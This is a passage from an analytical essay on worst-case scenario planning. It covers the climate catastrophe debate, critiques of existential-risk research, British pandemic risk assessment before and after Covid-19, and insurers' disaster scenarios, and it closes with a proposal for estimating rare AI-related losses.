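Several of their reasons for studying the worst cases fit the prioritisation argument. A government that wants to choose the policy with the least bad worst outcome has to know what the worst outcomes are. It also needs to know this to judge emergency measures such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Spraying might improve the typical outcome but worsen the worst one, because temperatures would rise abruptly if something interrupted it.

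Kemp and colleagues also wrote that knowing the worst cases "can compel action", as the idea of nuclear winter did in the 1980s. This reason for studying catastrophes is more open to the objection that imagined disasters distort attention. Researchers who want to compel action have a reason to choose the most frightening scenario, which may not be the one that best helps a government compare precautions.

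In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) agreed that catastrophes deserved study but denied that researchers were neglecting them. They counted mentions of emission pathways, which are projections of how much greenhouse gas people will emit, in the IPCC's two most recent reports on the impacts of climate change. The highest pathways, RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5, made up roughly half of the mentions, although many researchers had come to consider these pathways implausible. In *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, Pielke added that a Google Scholar search found about 20 new studies a day using these pathways in 2022.

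The criticism also applied to *Climate Endgame* itself. Its projection that some 2 billion people would live in extremely hot places by about 2070, compared with 30 million today, used the SSP3-7.0 pathway. That pathway assumes no climate policy and a world still relying heavily on coal in 2100, which Burgess and colleagues also thought implausible. They proposed a lower-emissions pathway as a more realistic high case, with 2.1 to 3.5 °C of warming by 2100 and economic damage of about 2 to 15 per cent of world output. They feared that more work on catastrophes would crowd out research on futures like this one.

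They also suggested that climate catastrophism might be contributing to poor mental health among the young. In an international survey, 45 per cent of young people said that thoughts about climate change negatively affected their daily lives, and 40 per cent were hesitant to have children. This is weak evidence against catastrophe research, because the figures are about climate change in general, and young people could be distressed by ordinary forecasts or by the heatwaves they have lived through. In *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022) raised a related worry. They called the research agenda necessary but warned that it could make climate change look unsolvable and so lead to hopelessness and inaction.

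Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, objected that their critics had counted the wrong thing, because an emission pathway describes only what people emit. A study of crop yields under RCP8.5, for example, can leave out whether failed harvests would start a war. They accepted that emissions as high as those in the top pathways looked unlikely, but argued that the same temperatures could result if the climate responded more strongly than expected or if emissions continued for longer. They thought that neglecting extreme risks or engaging in pure speculation would harm mental health more than informed discussion would, but they had no data for this either.

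Researchers may have paid plenty of attention to extreme emissions but too little to social collapse. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to perspective piece commenting on exploring catastrophic climate change scenarios* (2022), the climate scientist Nigel Arnell, who was not involved in the research, said that there were more studies of high emissions than Kemp and colleagues recognised. But he agreed that these studies tended to examine direct impacts and neglected how one crisis can set off another.

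The evidence on emissions available by late 2022 favoured the critics. Kemp and colleagues had written that the world was on course for 2.1 to 3.9 °C of warming by 2100. Pielke points out that the analysis behind this range used emissions data only up to 2015, and that newer work projected between 2 and 3 °C under current policies. But lower emissions do not rule out extreme warming. Even for the pathway that Burgess and colleagues preferred, the range extends half a degree above the 3 °C threshold.

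Both sides needed probabilities to make their case. One said that high temperatures received too little attention given how likely they were, and the other said that the most popular pathways were implausible. The dispute illustrates the earlier objection to the third premise, that anyone who chooses a scenario has already judged how likely it is.

### One in twenty or one in ten billion

The two sides also produced probabilities of catastrophe that differed by a factor of 500 million. In their reply, Kemp and colleagues divided the risk into five layers: emissions, the response of the Earth system, the impacts, the fragility of societies and the way people react. They supposed, purely as an illustration, that each layer had a 99 per cent chance of a non-catastrophic outcome and that the layers were independent. The chance that at least one would go wrong is then:

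1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.05, or 1 in 20

Pielke called this a simple mathematical mistake and multiplied the chances of failure instead:

0.01⁵ = 0.0000000001, or 1 in 10 billion

Both calculations are correct, but the first gives the chance that at least one layer fails and the second gives the chance that all five do. Neither describes a climate catastrophe well. High emissions would do little harm if the climate barely responded, so one failure may not be enough to cause a catastrophe. A fragile society might collapse after moderate warming, so all five failures may not be needed. If any two were enough, the chance of catastrophe would be about 1 in 1,000.

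How the layers combine therefore matters a great deal, and *Climate Endgame* proposes studying it. Its importance is a better argument for the research than the 5 per cent figure, because someone who doubts that emissions will be high can still want to know how many things have to go wrong before a society collapses.

### Hidden values and dangerous precautions

Attention to an imagined disaster can also lead governments to do harm. Burgess and colleagues cited the overpopulation scares of the 1960s and 1970s, which contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy, with up to 100 million coerced abortions. Kemp and colleagues replied that understanding an extreme risk does not automatically support dictatorial measures, and that research on nuclear winter had strengthened campaigns for disarmament. Pielke, however, quotes the historian Lawrence Badash,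 who wrote that the Reagan administration also adopted the idea of nuclear winter and claimed that its arms build-up was preventing it.

Luke Kemp, lead author of *Climate Endgame*, had already made a similar criticism of research on existential risk. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024), first circulated in 2021, argues that the field's choice of dangers depends on values that most people do not share. Its main example is Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, which includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest control over nature that is physically feasible. Under this definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

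They also see a bias in the choice of hazards. Researchers have far less data to constrain what they say about AI than about climate change, so the story of how AI kills everyone can seem more complete. They warn that a field looking for a single hazard that kills everyone "will end up writing science fiction". The forecasters in Istanbul were similarly swayed by a complete story.

The philosopher Toby Ord, another target of the criticism, tries to avoid building in one set of values. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and leaves open what that potential is. He thinks people should first make the world safe, then take their time deciding together what future they want. Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can protect humanity's potential without first having some idea of what it is. This criticism is fair where the feared outcome is stagnation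 or a particular kind of society, but it is much weaker for extinction, which Cremer and Kemp accept most people would want to avoid. They recommend studying the causes of extinction separately from the ethics of what humanity should become.

Their other main concern is how governments might respond. Larger threats make emergency powers easier to justify, and extinction is among the largest. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, greatly expanding the government's powers of surveillance and detention. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study that found more deaths from natural disasters where governments used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. This is only a correlation, but it does not support the idea that emergency powers save lives.

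Those who raise this objection are most critical of Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that someone may one day invent a technology that destroys civilisation by default. Bostrom considered how a society could survive such an invention, and described a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officers can send drones or police to intervene. In his defence, he calls for such surveillance only if the dangerous technology is possible, and his system includes AI that watches the officers to prevent abuse. He also considered halting technological development instead, but thought this hardly realistic and extremely damaging.

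Cremer and Kemp reply that the article offers policy recommendations, including that in some scenarios the surveillance would have to be in place before anyone invents the technology. This is the pattern that Nordmann criticised, but much more is at stake than a misdirected ethics debate, because the surveillance would be real even though the technology is hypothetical. Cremer and Kemp also deny that halting a technology is unrealistic, citing a 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research. However, one treaty is weak evidence that governments could stop a technology with far greater military or commercial value.

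Their remedy is to put proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens, who would have to live with the risk and the precaution. Such assemblies seem better suited to deciding which risks are acceptable than to estimating how likely those risks are, because the public's estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on how the question is worded.

A planner can also count the dangers of a precaution as part of its cost. Suppose a surveillance system costs £1 billion a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of enabling abuses that do £1 trillion of harm. The expected harm adds £10 billion to the yearly cost, so the disaster has to be eleven times as likely to justify the system as it would if there were no risk of abuse. A scenario of how officials might abuse the system would then be as relevant to the decision as a scenario of the disaster.

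## Worst-case planning in Britain before and after Covid-19

From 2005 until just before Covid-19, British officials compared possible emergencies by writing a worst-case scenario for each, and pandemic influenza consistently ranked as the most serious. They stated that the scenarios were not predictions. Covid-19 was caused by a different kind of virus. Baroness Hallett, who chaired the public inquiry into Britain's preparedness, concluded in its *Module 1 report* (2024) that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

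### From a worst case to a plan

The Cabinet Office compiles the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified list of the most serious risks to the country, and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. The department responsible for each risk writes its scenario, so the Department of Health and Social Care writes the pandemic scenarios.

According to an undated guide to the method, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, a danger must be serious enough to challenge central government to get onto the list, and there must be evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that it will happen in the next year. (One passage converts this to 0.00001 per cent, which is actually 1 in 10 million.) For a deliberate attack, officials can rely instead on evidence that someone has the intent and ability to carry it out and that the country is vulnerable. They also try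 not to list several scenarios with very similar consequences, so they may leave out a danger whose impact resembles that of a more likely one.

The department then uses past cases, data or intelligence to describe a "challenging yet plausible" version of the event, and consults experts. Every danger gets a worst case, so nobody compares the best case of one with the worst case of another. Officials score the harm from 0 to 5 on many indicators, including deaths, evacuations, public outrage and lost fuel supplies. They combine the scores and plot the result against likelihood on a grid. Dangers in the red area are likely to need their own plans, while more general plans cover most of the others.

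Many planners work from "planning assumptions" rather than from any single scenario. Each assumption states the largest amount of one kind of harm that any scenario on the list would cause. The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) illustrates this with invented numbers. If an industrial accident would injure 200 people, a terrorist attack 400 and a flood 1,000, planners prepare for 1,000 casualties. Hospitals that can treat 1,000 people can do so whatever the cause of injury, which also gives the country some protection against events that nobody foresaw. But the method starts from the number of injured, so planners don't learn from it how to reduce that number.

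Officials wanted each worst case to be read as "a scenario, not a prediction". They also warned readers of the 2019 assessment not to let a danger's colour or position on the grid determine strategy, a wise warning given the errors such grids produce. The guide to the method is less cautious and includes a diagram of how to use the grid "to drive planning".

### 820,000 deaths and 200

The 2019 assessment contained two scenarios for new human infections. One was an influenza pandemic like that of 1918. The other was an emerging infectious disease, for which the health department took its figures from the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease.

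| | Influenza pandemic | Emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 |
| Casualties | 32.8 million | 2,000 |
| Overall impact score | 5 | 3 |
| Assumed effect of countermeasures | None | Contact tracing controls the outbreak |
| Contact tracing and quarantine on the list of what a response needs | No | Yes |

The influenza pandemic would kill 4,100 times as many people as an emerging infection. Officials put the chance of a pandemic at about 3 per cent a year. On these figures, a programme against influenza would save more expected lives than an equally effective one against emerging infections, even if an emerging infection were certain to arrive every year. This looks like an ideal case for the prioritisation argument, because influenza would rank first under any reasonable forecast of either danger.

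However, the 820,000 influenza deaths would occur if no countermeasure worked, whereas the 200 deaths from an emerging infection are those that would remain after contact tracing had worked. In the formula for the value of a precaution, *H* is the harm without the precaution, so only the influenza figure belongs there. An emerging infection that escaped the contact tracers could have killed far more than 200 people, and a scenario describing this would have shown why the country might need many more tracers. Influenza might still have ranked first, and Hallett accepts that it was and remains the greatest pandemic risk, but its lead would have been much smaller.

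The health department's own advisers had been more careful. In 2013 the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens said that an event like SARS was likely, but that beyond this it could not estimate likelihood or impact. The figure of 200 stayed the same despite this caveat, and even though the Cabinet Office gave the 2019 scenario a low confidence rating and mentioned that a new coronavirus could be part of a global outbreak.

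Preparations followed the two figures closely. For influenza, the government stockpiled medical supplies and worked on plans for a surge of patients and for handling the dead. For emerging infections, the health service in England opened four two-bed treatment centres for dangerous airborne diseases. Public Health England, the agency responsible for tracing contacts, used "large scale" to mean a few hundred cases. Covid-19 spread as widely as the influenza in the first scenario but required the contact tracing in the second, and nobody had built a tracing system for that many cases.

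### The case for a second pandemic scenario

Dame Deirdre Hine had pointed to part of the problem in her 2010 review of the response to the swine flu pandemic, which had turned out much milder than planners expected. She recorded unease that people could interpret a reasonable worst case as a prediction rather than as one scenario to plan for. Hallett agrees, and recommends several scenarios for each danger, up to and beyond the reasonable worst case.

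A briefing for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, shows how easily a worst case can be mistaken for a forecast. It gave the likelihood of a pandemic as 3 per cent a year, because there had been three in the 20th century, and the deaths in the reasonable worst case as 750,000. A minister who multiplied the two would get an expected loss of 22,500 deaths a year. But the 3 per cent covers all pandemics, and only one of the three, in 1918, resembled the worst case. The probability of a pandemic that severe would be nearer 1 per cent a year, and the expected loss would be 7,500 deaths a year. Labelling the figure a worst case, as the briefing did, does not by itself prevent this mistake.

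Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended the use of so few scenarios. She told the inquiry that nobody could reasonably plan for everything, and that the system relied on identifying useful capabilities and adapting them quickly. She said that using several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources, and that her secretariat "did not realistically have the capacity".

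This is a fair defence for most of the list, since writing five scenarios for every danger would multiply the work by five. It is much weaker for the danger that officials ranked highest. Hallett cites an estimate that the government's spending on Covid-19 will total more than £376 billion. If a pandemic that costly has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, preparations that would cut the spending by just 1 per cent are worth about £38 million a year, enough to employ many officials. A second scenario would have saved money only if someone had acted on it.

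Some witnesses and departments called Covid-19 a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. Hallett rejects this, because two earlier deadly coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. That is easier to say in hindsight, and experts across the Western world had also ranked influenza first. But she criticises officials for treating influenza as representative of every possible pandemic, not for failing to predict Covid-19.

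### Deaths that planners took as given

The only pandemic strategy for the whole country dated from 2011, and it too was about influenza. It assumed that a new virus would almost certainly be impossible to contain, and that local measures to slow its spread could not be relied on to buy time. Planners were to "cope with" between 210,000 and 315,000 additional deaths in as little as 15 weeks. Hancock told the inquiry that this was a strategy "for dealing with the disastrous effect of a pandemic" instead of preventing one. He had been responsible for the strategy for a year and a half before Covid-19 arrived, so he had an interest in blaming it, but his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed with him. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, said he "half" agreed, because it was also sensible to have a plan for when everything else fails.

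Whitty's qualification is important because a planner should estimate *H* from a scenario in which no countermeasure works. The Cabinet Office left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario because their effect would depend on the virus. Planners made their mistake at the next step, when they estimated *r*, the share of the harm that a precaution would avert. They in effect assumed that *r* was close to zero for measures to stop the infection spreading, and so had no reason to pay for them.

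There was evidence against this assumption. In 2005 the Health Protection Agency reported that contact tracing, quarantine and voluntary isolation had controlled SARS in other countries without a vaccine, a rapid test or an effective treatment. South Korea quarantined about 17,000 people during a MERS outbreak in 2015, and afterwards built laboratory networks that could expand testing quickly. In early 2020 South Korea and Taiwan identified and isolated people with Covid-19 much sooner than Britain could. A virus that spreads as easily as influenza is harder to contain than SARS, so this evidence doesn't prove that the same measures would have stopped a pandemic in Britain, but it was reason enough to study them.

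Ministers abandoned the 2011 pandemic strategy and improvised. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the Covid-19 inquiry that there were no guidelines for when to impose a lockdown and no clear expectations of what it would achieve. Planners had also not examined the harm a lockdown could do. In 2022 an official board noted that the risk assessments still omitted this harm, although lockdown partly accounted for a 25 per cent fall in national output between February and April 2020.

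In 2013 Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister that officials used the assessment fairly well for handling emergencies and clearing up afterwards, but only "variably" for decisions about prevention. He raised the neglect of prevention twice more in 2014, and told the inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record".

The connection between assessment and planning could be even weaker. Between 2008 and 2019, official risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When the inquiry asked to see it, the government produced only interim plans belonging to two health agencies, and Hallett is not satisfied that a national plan ever existed.

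Hallett recommends that officials use a scenario to decide which capabilities to build, then use the capabilities they actually have to reassess the risk. A virus would do less harm in a country that can test and trace on a large scale, so the same scenario should receive a lower score there.

### Gaps that the exercises found

The British exercises were good at exposing gaps. Officials had found most of the important weaknesses years before Covid-19.

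| Gap | Where it had come up | Position when Covid-19 arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Contact tracing | Exercise Shipshape (SARS), 2003 | Worked only for small numbers |
| Quarantine | Exercise Alice (MERS), 2016 | A study of East Asian methods was on hold |
| Extra capacity in hospitals and social care | Exercise Cygnus (influenza), 2016 | Plans unfinished |
| Health checks at the border | Exercise Shipshape, 2003, and a review of the response to Ebola | No overall framework for weighing the options |

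Exercise Alice most closely resembled the Covid-19 pandemic. Participants imagined 50 confirmed cases of MERS in England and about 650 contacts, discussed how South Korea had managed its outbreak, and agreed on 12 actions. These included a plan for expanding diagnostic testing, a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone. Some were partly carried out, but nobody finished the briefing paper or the planning for quarantine.

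Exercise Cygnus was much larger. For three days in October 2016, more than 950 people from government, the health service, local agencies and prisons acted out an influenza pandemic with 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. They concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". But the exercise began in the seventh week of the pandemic, when the virus had already spread, so the participants could not practise stopping it.

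The exercises therefore had the same gap as the scenarios. No exercise in any part of the United Kingdom tested an emerging infection on the scale of a pandemic. Officials could learn from the exercises that they had too few hospital beds for an influenza pandemic, but not that they had too few contact tracers for an emerging infection that spread as widely.

Officials were much worse at acting on the results. In February 2017 a committee of ministers discussed the response to Cygnus and wanted scenarios for different kinds of pandemic, as well as a study of more radical ways to control transmission. Both would have helped in 2020, but the board that officials set up to carry out the work left them out of its plan. The board was supposed to finish in early 2018. It did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and in June 2020 the government had still not finished implementing 14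 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus.

Part of the reason was that the government had moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. The Cabinet Office had decided not to list Brexit as a separate danger in the 2019 assessment, so the government was moving staff from the highest-ranked natural hazard to a danger that was not on the list. This may have been reasonable, since a disorderly exit was months away and a pandemic might have been decades away. Two former ministers told the inquiry that the preparations had helped with Covid-19, because the government had hired about 15,000 extra staff and learned more about medical supply chains. Even so, the government evidently assigned staff more by deadline than by ranking. Hallett also points out that the pandemic work was already late before the Brexit preparations interrupted it.

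### How much likelihood should count

In 2021 the government commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to carry out the first external review of its risk assessment. The Academy advised that likelihood "should not be the main driver for prioritisation", because it is hard to estimate with confidence for every danger. It said priorities should depend on impact and on how well prepared the country is. Hallett agrees, as do Walport and his successor as chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance. The former minister Oliver Letwin told the inquiry that very unlikely events with huge impacts will still have huge impacts if they occur.

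This advice is hard to reconcile with a list that includes only dangers with a likelihood of at least 1 in 100,000 a year. That threshold can exclude the wrong things. An event with a 1 in 110,000 chance a year of killing all 67 million people in Britain would be left out, although its expected toll would be about 600 deaths a year. The emerging infection scenario of 2019 was included, although it could not have killed more than 200 people a year even if it had happened every year.

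But planners still need some test of likelihood, because studying impact and preparedness helps them estimate *H* and *r* but not *p*. Without such a test, the most lethal disaster anyone can describe would always come first. Hallett relies on likelihood herself when she argues that SARS and MERS made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable, and when she calls influenza the greatest risk. The Academy's advice makes most sense if it means that officials should use rough probabilities to screen and compare dangers, and spend the rest of their effort on what would reduce the harm.

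The rule against listing scenarios with similar consequences probably kept a coronavirus pandemic off the list. The threshold was probably not the reason in this case either, because after two deadly coronavirus outbreaks in little more than a decade, few experts would have put the chance of a worse one below 1 in 100,000 a year. Under the rule, one pandemic scenario seemed to be enough for planning the response, since a coronavirus pandemic and an influenza pandemic could fill the same hospitals and mortuaries. But the two differ in how people can slow them down, which a planner interested in prevention needs to know.

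### The register since the pandemic

The government has corrected the most obvious omission. The pandemic scenario in the 2022 assessment (extracts in UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024) no longer specifies influenza or any particular route of transmission. In this scenario, half the population falls ill and 2.5 per cent of those people die, about 840,000 in total. The assessment now includes isolation of suspected cases and expandable contact tracing in its list of what a response needs.

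The assessment still has a separate scenario for a contained outbreak, with up to 2,000 cases, a quarter of them fatal, and up to 200,000 contacts to trace. Infected people in this scenario show symptoms before or when they become infectious, which makes them easier to find. The pandemic scenario still assumes that no countermeasure works, and the outbreak scenario still assumes that countermeasures succeed, but officials now say so openly. They also explain that an outbreak could become the pandemic if containment fails. Planners can therefore see what successful containment would be worth, which they could not see from the 2019 figures.

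In March 2026 the UK government replaced its 2011 strategy with the *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), which covers pandemics in general and sets out improvements for England to make by 2030. It draws on early findings from Exercise Pegasus, a national exercise planned for the autumn of 2025 that involved thousands of people. The full report is due in winter 2026, about a year after the exercise ended, but Hallett had asked for such reports within three months.

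Other changes are less complete. The UK government (2025) reported in July that it had set up panels of outside experts to challenge the assumptions behind each risk, and was developing software to show how one emergency could set off another. It had also begun work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot to compare the country's capabilities with a wider range of scenarios. A review of the whole method, including how to give alternative scenarios more prominence, was to begin late in 2025. The government declined to write the single strategy for all major emergencies that Hallett had recommended, calling it unwieldy.

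The UK government published the latest edition of its public register, the *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026. It contains 95 risks, eight of which are linked scenarios. Seven of the risks are new, including cyber attacks on water infrastructure and interference in elections and other democratic processes. The government again called the register a planning tool, not a prediction, in the Cabinet Office's announcement, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*. "Disease X", a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, has the highest impact score and a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent over five years. Officials still plan for the consequences that different emergencies share, with national stockpiles and response teams that would be useful in almost any emergency.

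It is not entirely clear whether the 5 to 25 per cent is the likelihood of the worst case or of any pandemic. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which uses a similar method, estimates the likelihood of the worst case. If the register does the same, its figure is higher than the 20th century alone would suggest, since one pandemic like that of 1918 in a hundred years implies slightly less than 5 per cent over five years. The old estimate of 3 per cent a year for any pandemic comes to about 14 per cent over five years, in the middle of the band. Officials may have good reasons to think that severe pandemics have become more likely, but a planner needs to know which likelihood the band gives.

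Comparisons between different kinds of danger have a similar problem. The UK government says that its standard scales let people compare threats accurately, yet it assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years and deliberate attacks over two, because attackers' plans change faster. It plots both on the same grid. If the threat stays constant, an attack with a 5 per cent chance of happening in two years has about a 12 per cent chance in five, but it would appear beside a flood with a 5 per cent chance in five years.

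The largest remaining weakness is that planning for shared consequences still favours response over prevention. Stockpiles and emergency teams help after many kinds of disaster, but contact tracing helps against only a few, so a planner looking for measures that suit every emergency may overlook it again. The new strategy and the pilot with the Academy could correct this if they lead to spending on measures that stop particular dangers early. The wording of the register will make no difference. Officials correctly said before 2020 that their scenarios were not predictions, but the country's contact-tracing system was still designed for a scenario in which an outbreak killed 200 people, which was not a good guide to priorities.

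## Joining written scenarios to estimates of likelihood and loss

In Britain, the department that wrote the scenario for an emerging infection also supplied the mistaken estimate of 200 deaths. One way to catch such mistakes is to have some people write the scenario and others estimate its likelihood and losses. This is a middle position between doing without probabilities and starting from them. Writing the scenario first establishes exactly what is being estimated, and the estimates then limit how much money is spent on a scenario because it is vivid. Insurers already do part of this.

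### An attack that never happened

Insurers usually set their prices from records of past claims, but there have been too few large terrorist attacks to do this for terrorism insurance. The US Treasury has therefore described a hypothetical attack to insurers every year since 2017 and asked what it would cost them. The answers matter to the government because it has promised to pay part of insurers' losses from such attacks.

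In the scenario that insurers received in 2024, a bomb explodes in central Atlanta and contaminates part of the city. Each insurer had to identify which of its policies covered people and buildings in the area, add up the claims and say who would pay them. The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024) gives a total of about $10.1 billion. The government would have paid about $4.5 billion of that and recovered it later through a surcharge on businesses that buy insurance. Nearly all of the government's money would have gone to "captive" insurers, which companies set up to insure themselves. Large ordinary insurers would have received nothing, because each must first bear losses equal to a fifth of its yearly premiums, and none would have lost that much.

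Treasury officials were testing how a loss would be divided, and a story and a list of policies are enough for that. They did not ask how likely the attack was, which would have made little sense because they had set the story in 2023 and everyone who read it in 2024 knew the attack had not happened.

The 2026 scenario described a combined physical and cyber attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), insurers would lose about $14.6 billion, nearly nine tenths of it on cyber policies. The government would also have to pay large insurers about $1.1 billion, whereas it would have paid them nothing in the three previous scenarios. Officials could learn this without estimating how likely the attack was, but an insurer needs that estimate to price the cover.

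For cyber attacks, Treasury analysts do use probabilities. They ran three cyber scenarios through commercial software that simulates an attack thousands of times and estimates how likely a year's losses are to exceed various amounts. This produces a curve like the one Kaplan and Garrick equated with risk.

### Scenarios at Lloyd's

Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, also uses scenarios both with and without probabilities. Its members underwrite in groups called syndicates, and every syndicate must estimate its losses from a list of compulsory events, such as a Japanese earthquake, a terrorist attack or two Atlantic windstorms in a row. Lloyd's explains in *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)* that this tests whether each syndicate and the whole market could withstand the events. Each syndicate must also define two further events that could cause it serious losses and that the other scenarios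 don't cover. This is a sensible precaution, since the people who sold the policies are well placed to notice events missing from the list.

In a separate series, Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies attach probabilities to their stories. Lloyd's (2024) estimates that a severe pandemic would cost the world economy $13.6 trillion over five years, and gives an expected loss of $396 billion. Dividing one by the other gives the probability:

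396 ÷ 13,600 ≈ 2.9 per cent

In its notes on method, Lloyd's values scenarios for encouraging creative thinking rather than for predicting outcomes accurately, but the 2.9 per cent figure is still a forecast.

The period the forecast covers is also unclear. Lloyd's defines its probabilities over five years, but its glossary gives "average annual loss" as another name for the expected loss. The cyber scenario has a similar problem. Claims Journal (2023) reports that the scenario's mildest version has a 3.32 per cent chance in five years, but also describes it as a 1-in-30-year event, which would mean a chance of about 16 per cent. The pandemic figure is below the British government's band of 5 to 25 per cent for "Disease X" if it covers five years, but if it is annual, it comes to about 14 per cent over five years, near the middle of the band. The pandemics may also differ in size, but a reader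 has to establish the period before comparing the estimates.

### Writers and underwriters

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose to turn such exercises into a permanent institution for studying the risks of advanced AI. They contrast AI with medicine. If a new drug might damage the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and need only find out how often the drug causes it. With AI, analysts may not know which harm to look for. They may also assume that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far, a mistake the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

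The proposal sorts catastrophes into three classes: those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that "God alone knows", because nobody has thought of them. An event can move from unimagined to imagined, and from either class to observed, but never back, provided that people keep good records. Given enough time, people would observe every possible catastrophe, but they would have to suffer each one to learn about it, so Carpenter and colleagues want writers to imagine more of them first.

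An "agency", which could be an insurer, a charity or a government body, runs the process. A separate "community" of underwriters makes the estimates. They work in a cycle:

1. The agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe, including who acts and how each event leads to the next.
2. The underwriters estimate how likely the catastrophe is over a given period and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, they watch for real disasters and revise their estimates of those.
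4. The agency combines the estimates for imagined and observed catastrophes.
5. It publishes the story and the revised estimates.
6. It writes a new story, and the cycle starts again.

A story is most useful if it contains a point at which a different decision would have prevented or reduced the harm. Suppose an AI system running an electricity grid makes an error that spreads from region to region, and an operator could have contained it by disconnecting the first region. Underwriters can estimate the expected loss with and without the disconnection. If it is £100 million a year without it and £40 million with it, the ability to disconnect a region is worth £60 million a year.

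### A model of rare losses

The mathematics starts from a standard insurance model, in which the total loss is a sum:

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_*N*(*t*)

Here *X*(*t*) is the total loss up to time *t*, *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes by then, and each *Z* is the loss from one catastrophe. In the simplest version, catastrophes arrive at a constant average rate, λ, and one catastrophe does not make the next more or less likely. The losses vary around an average, ξ, and do not depend on when the catastrophes happen. The expected total loss is then λ × ξ × *t*.

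Suppose that the grid failure has a rate of 0.02 a year, or one every fifty years on average, and an average cost of £5 billion. Over ten years the expected loss is:

0.02 × £5 billion × 10 = £1 billion

If two failures in ten years cost £3 billion and £7 billion, *X*(10) would be £10 billion. But there is an 82 per cent chance of no failure in ten years, and an analyst who looked only at a ten-year record with no failures would estimate the risk as zero.

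Carpenter and colleagues correct for this with what they call a process-knowable risk estimate. They multiply the estimated rate of each catastrophe that people have seen or imagined by its estimated average loss, then add up the results.

| Catastrophe | Class | Rate per year | Average loss | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure of a large computing service | Observed | 0.1 | £1 billion | £100 million |
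| Failure of a national grid | Imagined | 0.02 | £5 billion | £100 million |
| Breakdown of power and transport across a continent | Imagined | 0.001 | £200 billion | £200 million |

The estimate is £400 million a year, whereas an analyst who uses only past events arrives at £100 million. A more realistic rival would do some casual speculation and pick up a fraction π of the imagined risk. With π at a quarter, that analyst's figure is £175 million, which falls short of the estimate by:

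(1 − π) × £300 million = £225 million

If casual speculation improves over time, the gap narrows, so the advantage of the formal process is greatest in its early rounds.

However, this calculation measures the shortfall against the new estimate, not against the true risk. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the rival analyst cannot estimate the imagined risks better than the underwriters can. They allow for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates but assume that these average zero. Under those assumptions, the estimate of the analyst who ignores imagined events is bound to be too low.

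The result can change if the underwriters are wrong in one direction. Suppose they overestimate the rate of the continental breakdown by a factor of ten. Its true expected loss is then £20 million a year, and the true total is £220 million. The new estimate is £180 million too high, while the figure based only on past events is closer, at £120 million too low. Carpenter and colleagues maintain that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios. Such speculation does help to discover dangers, but it improves their measurement only when the underwriters' errors are smaller than the risks that the other analyst leaves out.

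### Why the teams should be separate

Such errors are the main reason for keeping writers and underwriters separate. Someone who has spent weeks writing a disaster story may come to find it likely, whereas an underwriter who had no part in it can read it sceptically and assign it a very low frequency. Carpenter and colleagues assume in their model that underwriters mark down a story's frequency more when the story is more extreme.

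If the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, the combined estimate can wrongly cross a "red line", the level of expected loss at which a regulator would ban or delay an AI system. An analyst who had never taken part in the exercise might have avoided this mistake. Separating the two roles therefore helps only if the underwriters are sceptical, as the model assumes.

Tversky and Kahneman's experiment in Istanbul gives some reason to doubt that using estimators who did not write the story is enough, because the story about Poland swayed professional analysts who had no part in writing it. A stronger safeguard would be for some underwriters to estimate the chance of the outcome, such as a continental power failure from any cause, before they see the story. If other underwriters then gave the story a higher probability than the first group gave the outcome, the agency would know that the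 detail had misled them.

### Where the probabilities would come from

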